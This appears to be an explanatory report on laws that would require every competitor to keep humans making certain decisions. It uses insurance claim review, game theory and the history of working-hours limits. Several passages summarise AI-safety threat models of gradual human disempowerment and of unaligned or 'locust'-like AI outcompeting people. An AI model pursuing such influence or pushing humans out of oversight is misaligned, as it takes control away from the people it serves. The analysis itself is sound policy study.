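# Rules that require human decision-making from everyone, as a way to remove the competitive penalty for keeping it

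## Human involvement in decisions and what it costs a competitor

A collective mandate for human involvement is a rule that requires every competitor in an activity to keep a person involved in certain decisions, even where an AI system could make them alone. A few such rules already exist. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a health policy research organisation, reports that some US states let only a licensed clinician deny a health insurance claim on medical grounds. The case for wider use of such rules is based on competition. People may want to leave some decisions to humans even though AI makes them faster or more cheaply, but a firm or state that does so while its rivals use AI is at a disadvantage. A rule that binds all of them would remove that disadvantage.

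Two health insurers of equal size could handle claims differently. One has a doctor read the patient's file before it refuses to pay for a treatment, while the other lets an AI system read the claim and pay or refuse on its own. Each insurer is a principal, meaning the person, firm or state on whose behalf someone or something decides. Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision that the principal or its staff would otherwise make. The competitive penalty is whatever disadvantage the first insurer has against the second because it keeps its doctors.

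ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna, a large insurer, had partly replaced doctors' review of claims with software. Refusing a claim had usually required a nurse to screen it and a medical director to review it. Former executives said this cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for cheap tests. To make refusals cheaper, Cigna listed the tests it would accept for each illness and used software to compare claims with the list. Doctors still had to sign the refusals, but they did so in batches without opening patients' files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. When Cigna considered adding one nerve test to the list, its staff estimated that the company would refuse more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The matching software was more than a decade old and much cruder than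 current AI. In a survey of 93 insurers cited by KFF, 84% used AI or machine learning, though not always to decide claims.

### Money, speed and quality

The penalty has three parts, and they respond differently as AI improves.

The financial cost of keeping human decision-makers is the easiest to calculate. Suppose refusing a claim costs an insurer $300 if a doctor decides and $1 if AI does, and that the insurer owes nothing on the claim. Refusing a $350 claim saves an insurer with doctors $50 and a rival using AI $349. On a $250 claim, the insurer with doctors loses less by paying, while its rival saves $249 by refusing. Keeping doctors therefore costs their salaries plus the payouts on claims that have become too small to contest. As AI gets cheaper, the saving per decision approaches the full cost of the doctor but can't exceed it. The total cost of keeping doctors can still rise, because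 the rival can afford to examine claims too small to justify paying a doctor.

Speed matters little in this example, since a patient who waits weeks for an answer would hardly notice an extra hour. In other cases it can be essential. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, mention a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment. Requiring a human decision there would mean giving up the function. The problem also arises in office work with AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task without instructions for each. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that agents generate actions and intermediate results faster than users can meaningfully review them. If a person has to approve each step, every step adds a wait, so this part of the penalty grows with the length of the tasks that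 agents can finish alone.

The one advantage human involvement can give a competitor is better decisions. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to decide whether it will cover certain services. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous". Their complaints are not a comparison with human reviewers, but an insurer that keeps doctors deciding claims may well decide some kinds of claim better for now. As AI improves, that advantage shrinks and then becomes a disadvantage.

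Human decision-making may also get worse. Mitchell and colleagues collect studies that link prolonged use of automation to weaker skills, vigilance and critical thinking. Lisanne Bainbridge described this effect in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less ready to take over as the machine does more. The evidence on AI agents is still early and relies partly on users' own reports. If it holds up, a firm that keeps its staff but gives them AI advice could see the quality gap widen as AI improves and its staff's judgment declines.

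Competition rewards decisions that are good for the principal, but these may not be good for the person they affect. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose case ProPublica followed, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and it took two appeals and seven months before an outside doctor found the test justified. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal refusals from this system. An insurer profits from wrong refusals that nobody contests, so it can gain by delegating decisions to software that serves patients worse.

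### Forms of human involvement

"Human involvement" covers arrangements that have little in common beyond a person on the payroll. They run from strong to weak as follows.

| Form | What the person does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Making the decision | Weighs the case and decides, perhaps with AI advice | There is no decision |
| Approving it beforehand | Accepts or rejects what the AI proposes | There is no decision |
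| Being able to stop it | Watches the AI act and can halt or override it | The decision takes effect |
| Reviewing it on appeal | Reconsiders a decision that someone has contested | The decision stands |
| Being present | Is on the spot, with no set part in the decision | The decision takes effect |
| Supplying a share of output | Produces a required fraction of the work, while AI may produce the rest | The AI's output stands, but the firm misses its quota |

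The ranking is based on how much control a person has over each decision. Ranking by cost would give a different order, because an attendant with nothing to decide still draws a full salary, while a reviewer who hears a few appeals may cost almost nothing.

Illinois law takes the strongest form. According to KFF, only a "clinical peer" may refuse a claim there for lack of medical necessity, and an automated process may not do so alone. California's SB 1120 similarly reserves denials, delays and changes of care on medical grounds for a physician or another competent provider, according to a California State Senate summary written while it was still a bill. Both provisions cover decisions that go against the patient, and neither requires a doctor's involvement when the insurer pays.

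Review on appeal reaches far fewer decisions, and the number depends on how many people appeal. PBS News Hour reported from federal data that US health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them, or roughly 98,000. Members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within Medicare, appealed far more often. ProPublica reported in May 2023, from a congressional letter, that they appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and that about 80% of the refusals they appealed were overturned. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 80% figure can't be applied to all refusals, but it does suggest that review can change many decisions when people use it.

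Engineers and lawyers usually discuss the upper half of the table with two phrases, "in the loop" and "on the loop". Mitchell and colleagues trace this vocabulary to aviation, where the human prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the consequential act, and to machine learning, where human responses help to train the model. Baum and Laux propose a cleaner test based on what the process would do without the person. If the process yields no decision without that person's contribution, the human is in the loop. If it runs by default and the person can prevent, change or override the result, the human is on the loop. The line falls between the second and third rows of the table. A system that waits for approval has a human in the loop, and one that gives a person thirty seconds to object before it goes ahead has a human on the loop, even if their screens look identical.

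Writers on weapons make much the same distinction. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, IHRC (2013), define a human-on-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and applies force under an operator who can end the engagement. The US Defense Department calls this a human-supervised autonomous weapon system. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon selects targets and applies force without any human input. Human Rights Watch said in 2012 that supervision can be so limited that a human-on-the-loop weapon is in effect an out-of-the-loop one.

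Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the default today, but many expected a move to the weaker on-the-loop arrangement as confidence grows. One of them, who works on defence surveillance, described an exception in which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions and so rules out that move, however capable the technology becomes.

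### Two hard cases

A person who approves 10,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has 2.9 seconds for each. This is more realistic than it may seem. ProPublica found that a Cigna doctor had refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, about 3,000 per working day, which would take an hour at 1.2 seconds each. On Baum and Laux's definition, the approver is in the loop because nothing takes effect without the signature. They would not call this person an overseer, because an overseer must be prepared and able to monitor the process and intervene to reduce its risks. The case therefore belongs under approval beforehand, even if the signature never changes a decision. A signature that never does is hollow compliance, which meets only the letter of a rule. Companies have an economic incentive to settle for it, since giving each of the 10,000 decisions ten minutes of attention would keep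 about 208 people busy.

A person can also write a policy that AI applies to every case. Cigna's list worked this way with simpler software. People chose which tests went with which illnesses, and the software did the matching. People therefore made the policy applied to van Terheyden's claim, but they delegated the decision on the claim itself, with the power to change how later claims turned out. Baum and Laux class this arrangement as "anticipatory" control on the loop if the person can inspect the results and revise the limits. If the person can't, they regard it as ordinary system design. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a related term, "over the loop", for someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, an arrangement that scales well but reveals harm to individuals late.

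A rule that requires only that "a human must decide" leaves open which decision it covers. A firm would naturally apply it to the policy for handling claims, since writing one policy costs about the same for a hundred claims as for a million. Human involvement would then carry almost no competitive penalty, but few if any doctors would still read the files. To keep that review, the rule has to require a human decision on each claim.

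### Why anyone wants a human there

Some people want a human involved in a decision as a means to an end, either a better decision or someone who can explain it and answer for it. An energy-industry practitioner in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* wanted the first, arguing that humans should stay in the loop at the start and that firms can remove them step by step as confidence in the system builds. Evidence about accuracy should sway someone who thinks this way. If a good trial found that AI refuses fewer valid claims than doctors do, most of the case for requiring doctors would disappear. The wish for accountability would fade more slowly, because a patient may want a person to answer for a refusal however rarely refusals are wrong.

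Others want to decide because the decision is theirs. Voters do not hand over their ballots when they learn that a better-informed stranger would choose more wisely, and parents seldom let an expert name their child. Proof that AI decides more accurately does little to weaken this wish, but the more accurate AI is, the more people give up by deciding for themselves. An owner who would give up 1% of profits to keep running the family firm personally might not give up 50%.

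The insurance example involves almost only the first motive. An insurer takes no satisfaction in deciding, and although the patient may care a good deal about who decides, the patient is not the principal. Individuals, owners who run their own businesses, and perhaps electorates have the second motive. A mandate to protect it would have to stay in force even after people discovered that the machine decides better.

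### Where the worry comes from

In AI safety research, the worry that human preferences of this kind could be a handicap goes back at least to Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one that pursues goals people do not share) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans with aligned AI has an analogous strategy that captures about as much flexible influence. If this is true, people who start with most of the world's resources can expect to keep most of the influence, because they can copy (or "steal") whatever strategy works for their competitors. Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments and went through the ways it might fail.

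The eleventh of these is that people care about how they acquire resources, as well as how much they end up with. An AI that cares only about the final amount is not constrained in this way. In the insurance example, the insurer with doctors cannot copy its rival's strategy and keep its doctors, because that strategy is to do without them.

In the comments under the post, Wei Dai objected that an AI which respects its user's short-term preferences, including mistaken ones, will do worse in a long competition than one that optimises freely. Christiano answered that the preferences at issue were broad, such as making money while leaving the user in control of the company and its profits. That answer helps someone who is content to set the policy and let AI apply it, but not someone who wants to make the decisions along the way.

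Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) applied the worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests tolerably well partly because they needed human labour and thought. Once AI supplies both more competitively, decision-makers at every level will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist will eventually be replaced by those who do not. Firms that keep strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage, possibly so large that they could no longer compete.

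Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why the penalty grows. A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Human labour is subject to minimum wages, social security contributions and income tax, and AI has few equivalent burdens. Firms and workers who expect automation will also invest less in human skills, which makes automation more attractive when it comes. These arguments are based on incentives. Kulveit and colleagues do not measure the penalty in any industry, and their claim that AI will make better and faster business decisions was a forecast when they wrote.

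Their concern also complicates the distinction between wanting good decisions and wanting people to make them. They value human involvement as a means to good outcomes, but accurate AI does not resolve their concern, because every system might do what its operator asks while the economy as a whole drifts away from what people need.

"Gradual Disempowerment" lists several remedies, including laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI autonomy in particular domains, and restrict AI systems from owning assets or taking part in markets. It also lists taxes on AI revenues, partly to subsidise human participation in key sectors, and cultural norms that favour human agency. According to the paper, such limits would probably serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and if only some countries adopt one, the most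 powerful economies may end up in the states whose people have the least say.

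## The argument for one rule that binds everyone

The main argument for a collective mandate is much older than AI. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill argued that governments should generally let people judge their own interests, but he listed exceptions. One covered people who judge their interests correctly but can't act on that judgment unless others do the same. His example was a cut in factory work from ten hours a day to nine.

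Mill supposed that workers would earn as much, or nearly as much, for nine hours as for ten if they all stopped at nine, and that they generally wanted the change. A worker who left after nine hours while the others worked ten would lose his job or a tenth of his wages. A general promise to stop at nine would probably fail too, because the more workers kept it, the more each could gain by breaking it. Someone who stayed late would earn the old ten-hour wage for the first nine hours, plus another hour's pay. Mill expected so many people to do this that everyone would return to ten hours for no more money than before. A law with a penalty would assure each worker that the rest would stop too.

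He said he would not at that time recommend the nine-hour law in his example. He thought it would be better if most workers kept to nine hours by custom while a few chose to work longer. Whether shorter hours would drive the product out of some of its markets was, he said, a question of fact in every case.

A firm owner who wants people to keep making certain decisions is in much the same position as Mill's worker. She may be sure that she and her competitors would all prefer this, but still be unable to go first.

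### Helmets, houses and holidays

The economist Thomas Schelling opened his best-known treatment of the problem, *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), with ice hockey. His evidence was a set of interviews in a *Newsweek* report on why professionals played without helmets even after a stick had pierced the skull of one of them, Teddy Green. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the others didn't. If the league required helmets, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind." Another player announced that he would wear one from then on, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston could see that he hadn't. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret.

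Hockey players believed that a helmet would slow them down, but they also mentioned vanity and ridicule. A rule deals with both problems. Schelling pointed out that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a batting helmet that the league requires. Similarly, investors may think a firm old-fashioned if it keeps human decision-makers by choice, but not if the law requires it. In that case a mandate would lower the penalty in a way that couldn't be predicted from the firm's accounts.

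The helmet comparison also makes compliance with AI rules look easier to check than it is. Everyone in the rink can see whether a player is wearing a helmet. Schelling distinguished choices that are necessarily visible, like this one, from those that people can hide and those that they couldn't prove even if they wanted to. Whether a doctor really thought about a claim before refusing it is much closer to a hidden choice than a visible one.

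He also asked whether a better arrangement would last without enforcement once people reached it. Drivers who all keep to the same side of the road have no reason to switch, so an announcement may be enough. Whalers who have agreed on a catch limit can each still gain by exceeding it, so they need enforcement. Delegation looks more like whaling, because a firm whose rivals have all kept their staff has, if anything, the most to gain by replacing its own.

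Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell, argues that people compete away things they value when rank matters less for those things than for others. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) illustrates this with two imaginary choices. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. The second is between four weeks' holiday where others get six and two weeks where others get one. Most people say they would take the four weeks. Rank matters more for houses than for holidays, so people work too much and buy houses that are too big. If rank mattered equally for both, the gain from a relatively bigger house would cancel the loss from a relatively shorter holiday, and people would not give up holidays to compete for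 houses.

These are answers to hypothetical questions, but for firms the first half of the argument hardly needs a survey, since market share is relative by definition. The pleasure an owner takes in running her own business is mostly not relative, because it doesn't shrink when the owner across the street runs hers too. Firms will therefore tend to give up human involvement to gain market share, and end up with the same shares and less involvement.

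Some firms, however, will sell human service as a luxury, which gives them an advantage only as long as their rivals don't offer it. A mandate would end that advantage, so these firms may oppose one even if they sincerely believe in human judgment.

### A game with two firms

A small example shows when a rule helps. Two identical firms each choose whether to keep people making certain decisions or delegate those decisions. Keeping people is worth v = 6 to each firm's owners. It has an absolute cost of c = 4, whatever the rival does. If only one firm keeps people, it also suffers a relative loss of s = 5 as customers move to its rival, which gains the same 5.

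| | Rival keeps people | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps people** | +2 (rival +2) | −3 (rival +5) |
| **Firm delegates** | +5 (rival −3) | 0 (rival 0) |

If its rival keeps people, a firm gets 5 by delegating and 2 by keeping people too. If the rival delegates, the firm gets 0 by delegating and −3 by keeping people. Delegating is better by 3 either way, so both firms delegate and get 0, although each would get 2 if both kept people. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

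More generally, a firm keeps people without any rule only if v is greater than c + s, whatever its rival does. A rule that binds both firms gives each of them v − c. That makes three zones:

- If v is above c + s (here 9), firms keep people anyway and a rule changes nothing.
- If v is between c and c + s (here between 4 and 9), firms delegate although they would be better off if neither did. A rule helps both.
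- If v is below c (here 4), both firms are better off delegating, and a rule makes both worse off.

As AI gets better and cheaper, the penalty for doing without it rises. In the next table, v stays at 6, s stays at 5, and c increases.

| Absolute cost c | Each firm's result if both keep people | Result for a firm that keeps people alone | Extra gain from breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +2 | −3 | 3 |
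| 5.5 | +0.5 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | −1 | −6 | 6 |

The benefit of the rule (v − c) and the temptation to break it (c + s − v) always add up to s, so when progress in AI raises c by one unit, the benefit falls by one unit and the temptation rises by the same amount. When c is 5.5, the rule is barely worth having and needs much stronger enforcement than before. When c is 7, both firms would vote to repeal it. If better AI also lets a delegating firm win over more customers, s rises, which increases the temptation and leaves the benefit unchanged.

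With more firms, the number that the rule has to cover depends on c. Suppose there are eleven firms, and a firm with people loses half a point to each rival that delegates. When c is 4, a group of eight can gain by keeping people even if the other three refuse. Each of the eight gets 0.5, and the three outsiders get 4 apiece. Eight is the smallest group that gains from restraint while outsiders take advantage of it, a minimum to which Schelling paid particular attention. When c is 5.5, a single outsider wipes out the gain, so the group has to include all eleven. A rule with a few gaps may therefore work for years and then stop working as c rises, even if nobody has found a new gap.

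Two firms that meet year after year might keep human decision-making without a law. Each could threaten to delegate permanently as soon as the other does. A firm that delegated first would get 5 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 2 every year, so it should hold back if it values next year's profit at 60% or more of this year's. With c at 5.5, that threshold rises to 90%. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) gives the conditions for this kind of restraint: patient players, a game with no end, and actions that everyone can observe. Dasdan argues that neither AI development nor competition over productivity meets them. The third condition seems the hardest to meet here, because a doctor's attention is harder to observe than a hockey helmet.

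The game includes only the two firms, which matters for the health insurers described earlier. Their v is close to zero, which puts them in the third zone. A law requiring insurers to use doctors makes the insurers worse off, so its defenders have to argue that patients gain more than insurers lose. That may well be true, but it is an ordinary argument for consumer protection, and it would also apply to a monopoly, where there is no competitive penalty to remove. Conversely, a rule that suits every firm may be bad for customers. Schelling warned that people who need help to restrain themselves collectively may be "conspirators organizing a monopoly".

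### Six premises

The argument for a collective mandate needs six premises. Each has a main objection.

1. *Enough principals value human involvement.* People may say that they want a human to decide and then buy the cheaper service every time.
2. *The penalty is mostly relative.* If AI is simply much better or cheaper, a rule makes everyone give up a large benefit to protect a small one.
3. *The rule covers all serious rivals.* A competitor abroad, or one that ignores the law, can take business from those who comply.
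4. *Inspectors can tell real compliance from evasion.* A doctor who signs a refusal after a second or two produces the same signature as one who has read the file.
5. *The rule survives emergencies.* Slow decisions cost most in a war or a sudden crisis, which is when governments will want to suspend the rule.
6. *Compelling the unwilling is justified.* A person who would gladly let AI decide has to pay for a preference that only other people hold.

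The second premise is easy to overlook, because the size of the penalty doesn't show how much of it is absolute and how much is relative. In the game, a firm that is the only one to keep human decision-makers gives up 9, of which 4 is absolute and 5 is relative. The pressure to delegate would be the same if the split were 8 and 1 or 1 and 8, but a rule would leave each firm with −2 in the first case and +5 in the second. Evidence that firms with human decision-makers are losing to their rivals therefore can't show that a mandate would help them. One would also have to know how they would do if their rivals kept human decision-makers too.

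If either of the first two premises is false, the rule is a mistake even with perfect enforcement. If the third, fourth or fifth is false, the rule hurts whoever obeys it. An honest firm whose rival evades the rule gets −3, when it would have got 0 with no rule. A badly enforced mandate can therefore leave the people it was supposed to help worse off than they would be under unregulated competition.

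### "The AI Layoff Trap"

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reaches a similar result without assuming that anyone values human involvement. Its economic model has an industry of N identical firms, each of which chooses what fraction of its tasks to give to AI. Automating a task saves the firm the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI. This report writes that saving as g instead of the paper's s, because s already stands for the relative loss. Tasks get harder to automate, at a rate k, as a firm automates more of them.

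Workers who lose their jobs spend less, including on this industry's products, so each automated task costs the industry ℓ in lost sales. The N firms share the market equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/N, and its rivals lose the rest. Each firm therefore automates a fraction (g − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, while the fraction that would maximize the firms' combined profit is (g − ℓ)/k. The difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of firms.

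Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an AI that costs 30% of the wage, workers who spend half their income in the industry, and laid-off workers who replace 30% of their lost pay. For a wage of 1, g is then 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. With very many firms and k also set to 1, competition leads them to automate 70% of tasks, twice the 35% that would be best for them as a group. According to the profit formula, each firm's profit at 70% is exactly what it was before any firm automated. The lost sales and the cost of putting the AI in place have used up the whole saving, and the laid-off workers have lost their wages as well.

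The model's parameters are illustrations, not estimates. It covers one industry and one period, and its conclusion depends on laid-off workers failing to find equally good jobs. If they find better ones, the result reverses and firms automate too little. The paper says that layoffs on the scale required have not yet happened. It suggests looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, because cost-cutting technology should normally raise profits.

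In the model, a voluntary agreement among some firms closes only part of the gap, each member gains by breaking it, and rivals can't easily see how much a firm has automated. Universal basic income and taxes on profits don't change the gap, because neither changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. Retraining and giving workers a share of profits narrow it. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, only a Pigouvian tax on each automated task closes the gap, set at ℓ(1 − 1/N), the part of the loss that falls on rivals.

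The word "only" is too strong, because the paper compares six policies and a legal limit on automation is not one of them. In the model, each firm's profit rises with its own automation up to the competitive rate, which is 70% in the example. If the law forbade firms to automate more than 35% of tasks, every firm would automate exactly 35%, the same level the tax produces. Such a limit is a collective mandate, since it requires people to do at least 65% of the tasks. Firms would prefer the limit to the tax unless the government returned the tax revenue to them.

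A regulator would have to know how much each firm automates to enforce either the limit or the tax. If the cost of AI falls from 30% of the wage to 10%, the best rate of automation in the model rises from 35% to 55%, so the limit has to change, but the right tax stays at 0.35. If AI instead produces more per task than a worker does, the best rate stays the same but the right tax rises, because firms then also automate to take market share from each other. A government would therefore do better with the tax if it expects AI to become cheaper and with the limit if it expects AI to become more productive, though in practice AI does both.

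### A tax or a mandate

The economist Martin Weitzman gave the standard comparison of taxes and quantity rules in 1974. A regulator who knew all the costs could get the same result from either, but the choice matters when the regulator is unsure how much restraint costs firms. A tax fixes the price of an action but leaves its amount uncertain, which is safer when each additional unit does about the same harm. When harm rises steeply past some point, a quantity rule is safer because it fixes the amount, though it leaves the cost uncertain.

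In "The AI Layoff Trap", every automated task does the same harm, so uncertainty about the cost of AI favours the tax. But the harm from reducing human involvement may well rise sharply past a certain point. A hospital that delegates a few more diagnoses to AI each year might notice little until it has too few experienced doctors left to take over when the system fails. People who think a certain decision should never be left to a machine, as many do about killing, would also not be satisfied by a high price for leaving it to one.

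Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, favours taxes to curb races such as the one among job applicants, who buy ever more expensive suits to impress interviewers and end up with the same chance of the job as before. He models these taxes on pollution charges, which he considers unintrusive. He also applies Mill's test, that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and argues that restricting many such races passes it because those who fall behind suffer real harm. A family that can't keep up with local house prices, for instance, may have to send its children to a worse school.

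The two-firm game gives some support to this preference. A firm that delegates always takes 5 from its rival, so suppose the government taxes delegation at 5. When c is 4 or 5.5, both firms keep people, because delegating alone would gain a firm only 3 or 4.5 before tax. When c is 7, it would gain 6, so both firms delegate and pay the tax. The tax makes firms keep people while doing so is worth more than it costs, and lets them delegate once it isn't. To set the tax, the regulator needs to know only s, not v or c. When c is 7, a mandate would cost each firm 1 until somebody repealed it.

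A tax is also easier than a mandate on people who don't share the preference. Suppose the second firm's owners value human involvement at 1 instead of 6, and c is 4 again. A mandate gives the first firm +2 and the second −3. Under the tax, the second firm delegates, wins 5 from its rival and pays that 5 in tax. If the government passes the money to the first firm, the results are +2 and 0. The first firm does as well as it would under the mandate, and the second doesn't have to keep human involvement that its owners value at less than it costs.

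This result holds only if the government passes the money on and only the two firms' interests count. An insurer that paid a tax on every automated refusal would still refuse claims automatically, and no doctor would review the patient's case. A tax also needs a unit to count. Tasks in a factory are already hard to count, and an AI agent that makes a thousand small choices while drafting a contract may have made one decision or a thousand. A law avoids this problem if it specifies a decision, such as refusing a claim, and who must make it. Mandates therefore seem better suited to a few identifiable decisions that affect outsiders, and taxes to the general shift of work from people to machines.

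### Rivals that do not want to stop

Mill's workers all wanted shorter hours, and both firms in the first version of the game wanted to keep people. In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that discussions of competition often confuse this situation with a harder one.

In the easier situation, competition leaves every participant worse off than they would be under some available alternative. Two countries in an arms race, for example, would both rather have smaller arsenals and spend the money on something else. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such races, because everyone involved wants them to end and better technology may make commitments easier to trust.

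In the harder situation, one side's values are themselves an advantage, so the strategy-stealing assumption fails. His extreme case is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It would burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, which an agent with any other use for the galaxy would not do. It can't be persuaded to stop racing, because racing is what it wants. He also gives milder examples, such as a competitor willing to lie or one that never stops to reflect.

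The same problem can arise in the two-firm game. If the second firm's owners place no value on human involvement, a rule that binds both firms gives them −4 instead of 0, so they will never agree to it. The first firm can't pay them enough to change their minds, since it gains only 2 from the rule. A law that reaches them could still force them to comply, but it would override their wishes instead of helping both firms get what they want. Mill's argument doesn't justify such a law, which needs the sixth premise or an appeal to the interests of outsiders. A rival that no law can reach requires a different approach.

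Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a lot of constraint on competition of the second kind, and he is frightened by what that could involve. Whoever has the power to stop dangerous competitors from arising can also use it to entrench themselves, or to end experiment and growth. Requiring human involvement in insurance claims is far from that kind of power, but a rule that had to hold everywhere and permanently, even as the temptation to break it grew, would be closer to it.

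He also doubts that human labour is the right thing to protect. Once AI can do nearly everything, he expects people to be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work, so a future that depended on their labour would need "serious massive constraints on competition". He said he did not think this was the right path in the long term, but did not explain why. He suggested that the values that direct labour might survive instead, and gave the example of parents who hire a guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but it serves the parents' concern. AI could similarly do the work while people's values continued to direct it.

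Decisions fall on both sides of that line. A doctor who checks a claim against a policy is doing work that somebody else has specified, so Carlsmith's doubt applies in full once AI does it better. A voter choosing a government, or an owner deciding what her firm is for, is supplying the values that such work is supposed to serve. An AI could predict either person's choice, but if it made the choice for them, it would no longer be clear whose values were directing it. On Carlsmith's view, a permanent mandate would be easier to defend for this second kind of decision. There are also far fewer of these decisions, so keeping them in human hands would be less of a burden.

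## Limits on working hours

Mill's nine-hour day, published in 1848, was hypothetical, but Parliament had already limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. Like a rule requiring everyone to keep humans making decisions, a limit on hours stops everyone at once from competing in a way that most of them would rather avoid. Governments have passed such limits for two centuries, so there is much evidence about who gained from them and how people got around them.

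### Why long hours can be a race

*The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (Akerlof, 1976) explains why a firm that offers shorter hours for less pay might fail to attract good workers who want that bargain. In Akerlof's example, as described in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motives* (Rebitzer and Taylor, 2010), workers on a production line share the pay for what they produce together. Some are inclined to work hard and others are not, and the employer can't tell them apart.

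An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to overwork. Nine in ten workers are hard workers, who each produce 100 a day at a comfortable line speed. The rest are easygoing and produce 60 each. A faster line raises a hard worker's output to 105, but he would pay 15 to avoid the strain. An easygoing worker would pay 50. Hard workers choose the fast lines, which leave them with 90 after subtracting the strain. Easygoing workers stay on separate slow lines and earn 60, because a fast line would leave them with only 55.

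Suppose one firm then slows its line and offers 95. Hard workers gain 5 by moving there and easygoing workers gain 35, so the easygoing ones are the most eager to apply. If they fill half the jobs, average output is 80 and the firm loses an average of 15 per worker. If all firms slowed down together, one in ten workers at each firm would be easygoing, average output would be 96, and every worker could earn that much without the strain.

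A firm that limits working hours when its competitors don't is penalised by the kind of staff it attracts, not by losing customers. A firm known for keeping human decision-makers could have the same problem if the people most eager to join it were those whose judgement compares worst with AI's.

Large law firms seem to fit this model. Partners divide the profits, so a partner who works less still shares in what the others earn. Partners therefore want to promote junior lawyers, called associates, who will keep working hard, and years of long hours are a fairly convincing sign that they will. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, surveyed two large firms on the US East Coast. Most associates said they would prefer shorter hours for correspondingly lower pay, but their willingness to cut back depended on whether other associates did too.

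*Rat Race* (Bleakley, 1997) reports that partners in the survey said they cared most about the quality of an associate's work when considering promotion, and next about willingness to work hard. Quality is difficult to compare across a big firm, however, and about a third of partners considered hours a very important sign of quality. Associates believed hours mattered more than anything else for promotion.

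The survey covered only two firms, but it is useful because of the condition that associates attached to their answers. A later poll was much larger but less informative. In Above the Law's *A Question for Biglaw Associates* (2007), 84.2% of the 2,377 associates who answered an unscientific online survey said they would accept less money for lower hours requirements. That could mean that they were caught in a race, or just that they disliked their contracts. ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches* quotes a partner at a firm that paid new associates $145,000 and required 2,000 billable hours a year. The partner said that lowering the requirement for everyone would not work, because most recruits wanted top pay.

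Barlevy and Neal (2017), in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, offer a rival explanation in which the long hours are useful. Neither new lawyers nor their firms know whether the lawyers would make good partners, and the more tasks the lawyers do, the sooner everyone finds out. Barlevy and Neal point out that lawyers with about ten years' experience who leave private practice or the partnership track cut their hours sharply, although their hourly earnings often rise. But people would also cut their hours after leaving a wasteful rat race, so this evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. If Barlevy and Neal are right, a cap on hours would leave firms with less information about whom to promote, and more of the penalty would be absolute than the rat-race model implies.

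Long hours alone aren't evidence that competition is to blame. Miller, Petrie and Segal (2019), in *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?*, hired students to test a tablet program for a flat $25. The students had to work for ten minutes and could stay for up to forty. In groups of four where the most productive member won an extra $30, 55% stayed the full forty minutes, compared with 7% of those on flat pay, and total effort rose by more than 80%. But effort rose by about as much when the researchers paid students for their own output, with no contest. People work longer when it pays, whether or not anyone else loses by it. A rule can remove a relative penalty only when someone does lose.

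### The Factory Acts

Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner, promoted Britain's first factory law in 1802. It limited the working day of apprentices in cotton mills to twelve hours and left enforcement to visitors appointed by local magistrates. According to the University of Oxford's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, magistrates gradually stopped appointing visitors, the visitors rarely filed reports, and owners increasingly failed to register their mills. Peel was one of the few who kept registering, but weak enforcement meant his rivals could ignore the law.

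In the early 1830s, committees of mill workers, together with some Tory politicians and clergy, campaigned for a ten-hour day. Parliament's Act of 1833 fell short of this, limiting children under 13 to 48 hours a week and teenagers under 18 to twelve hours a day. It also largely exempted silk mills, which employed the highest proportion of children. But it created salaried inspectors. Martin's *Leonard Horner*, a portrait of the inspector who covered much of Lancashire until 1859, credits him and his colleagues with making the law a success.

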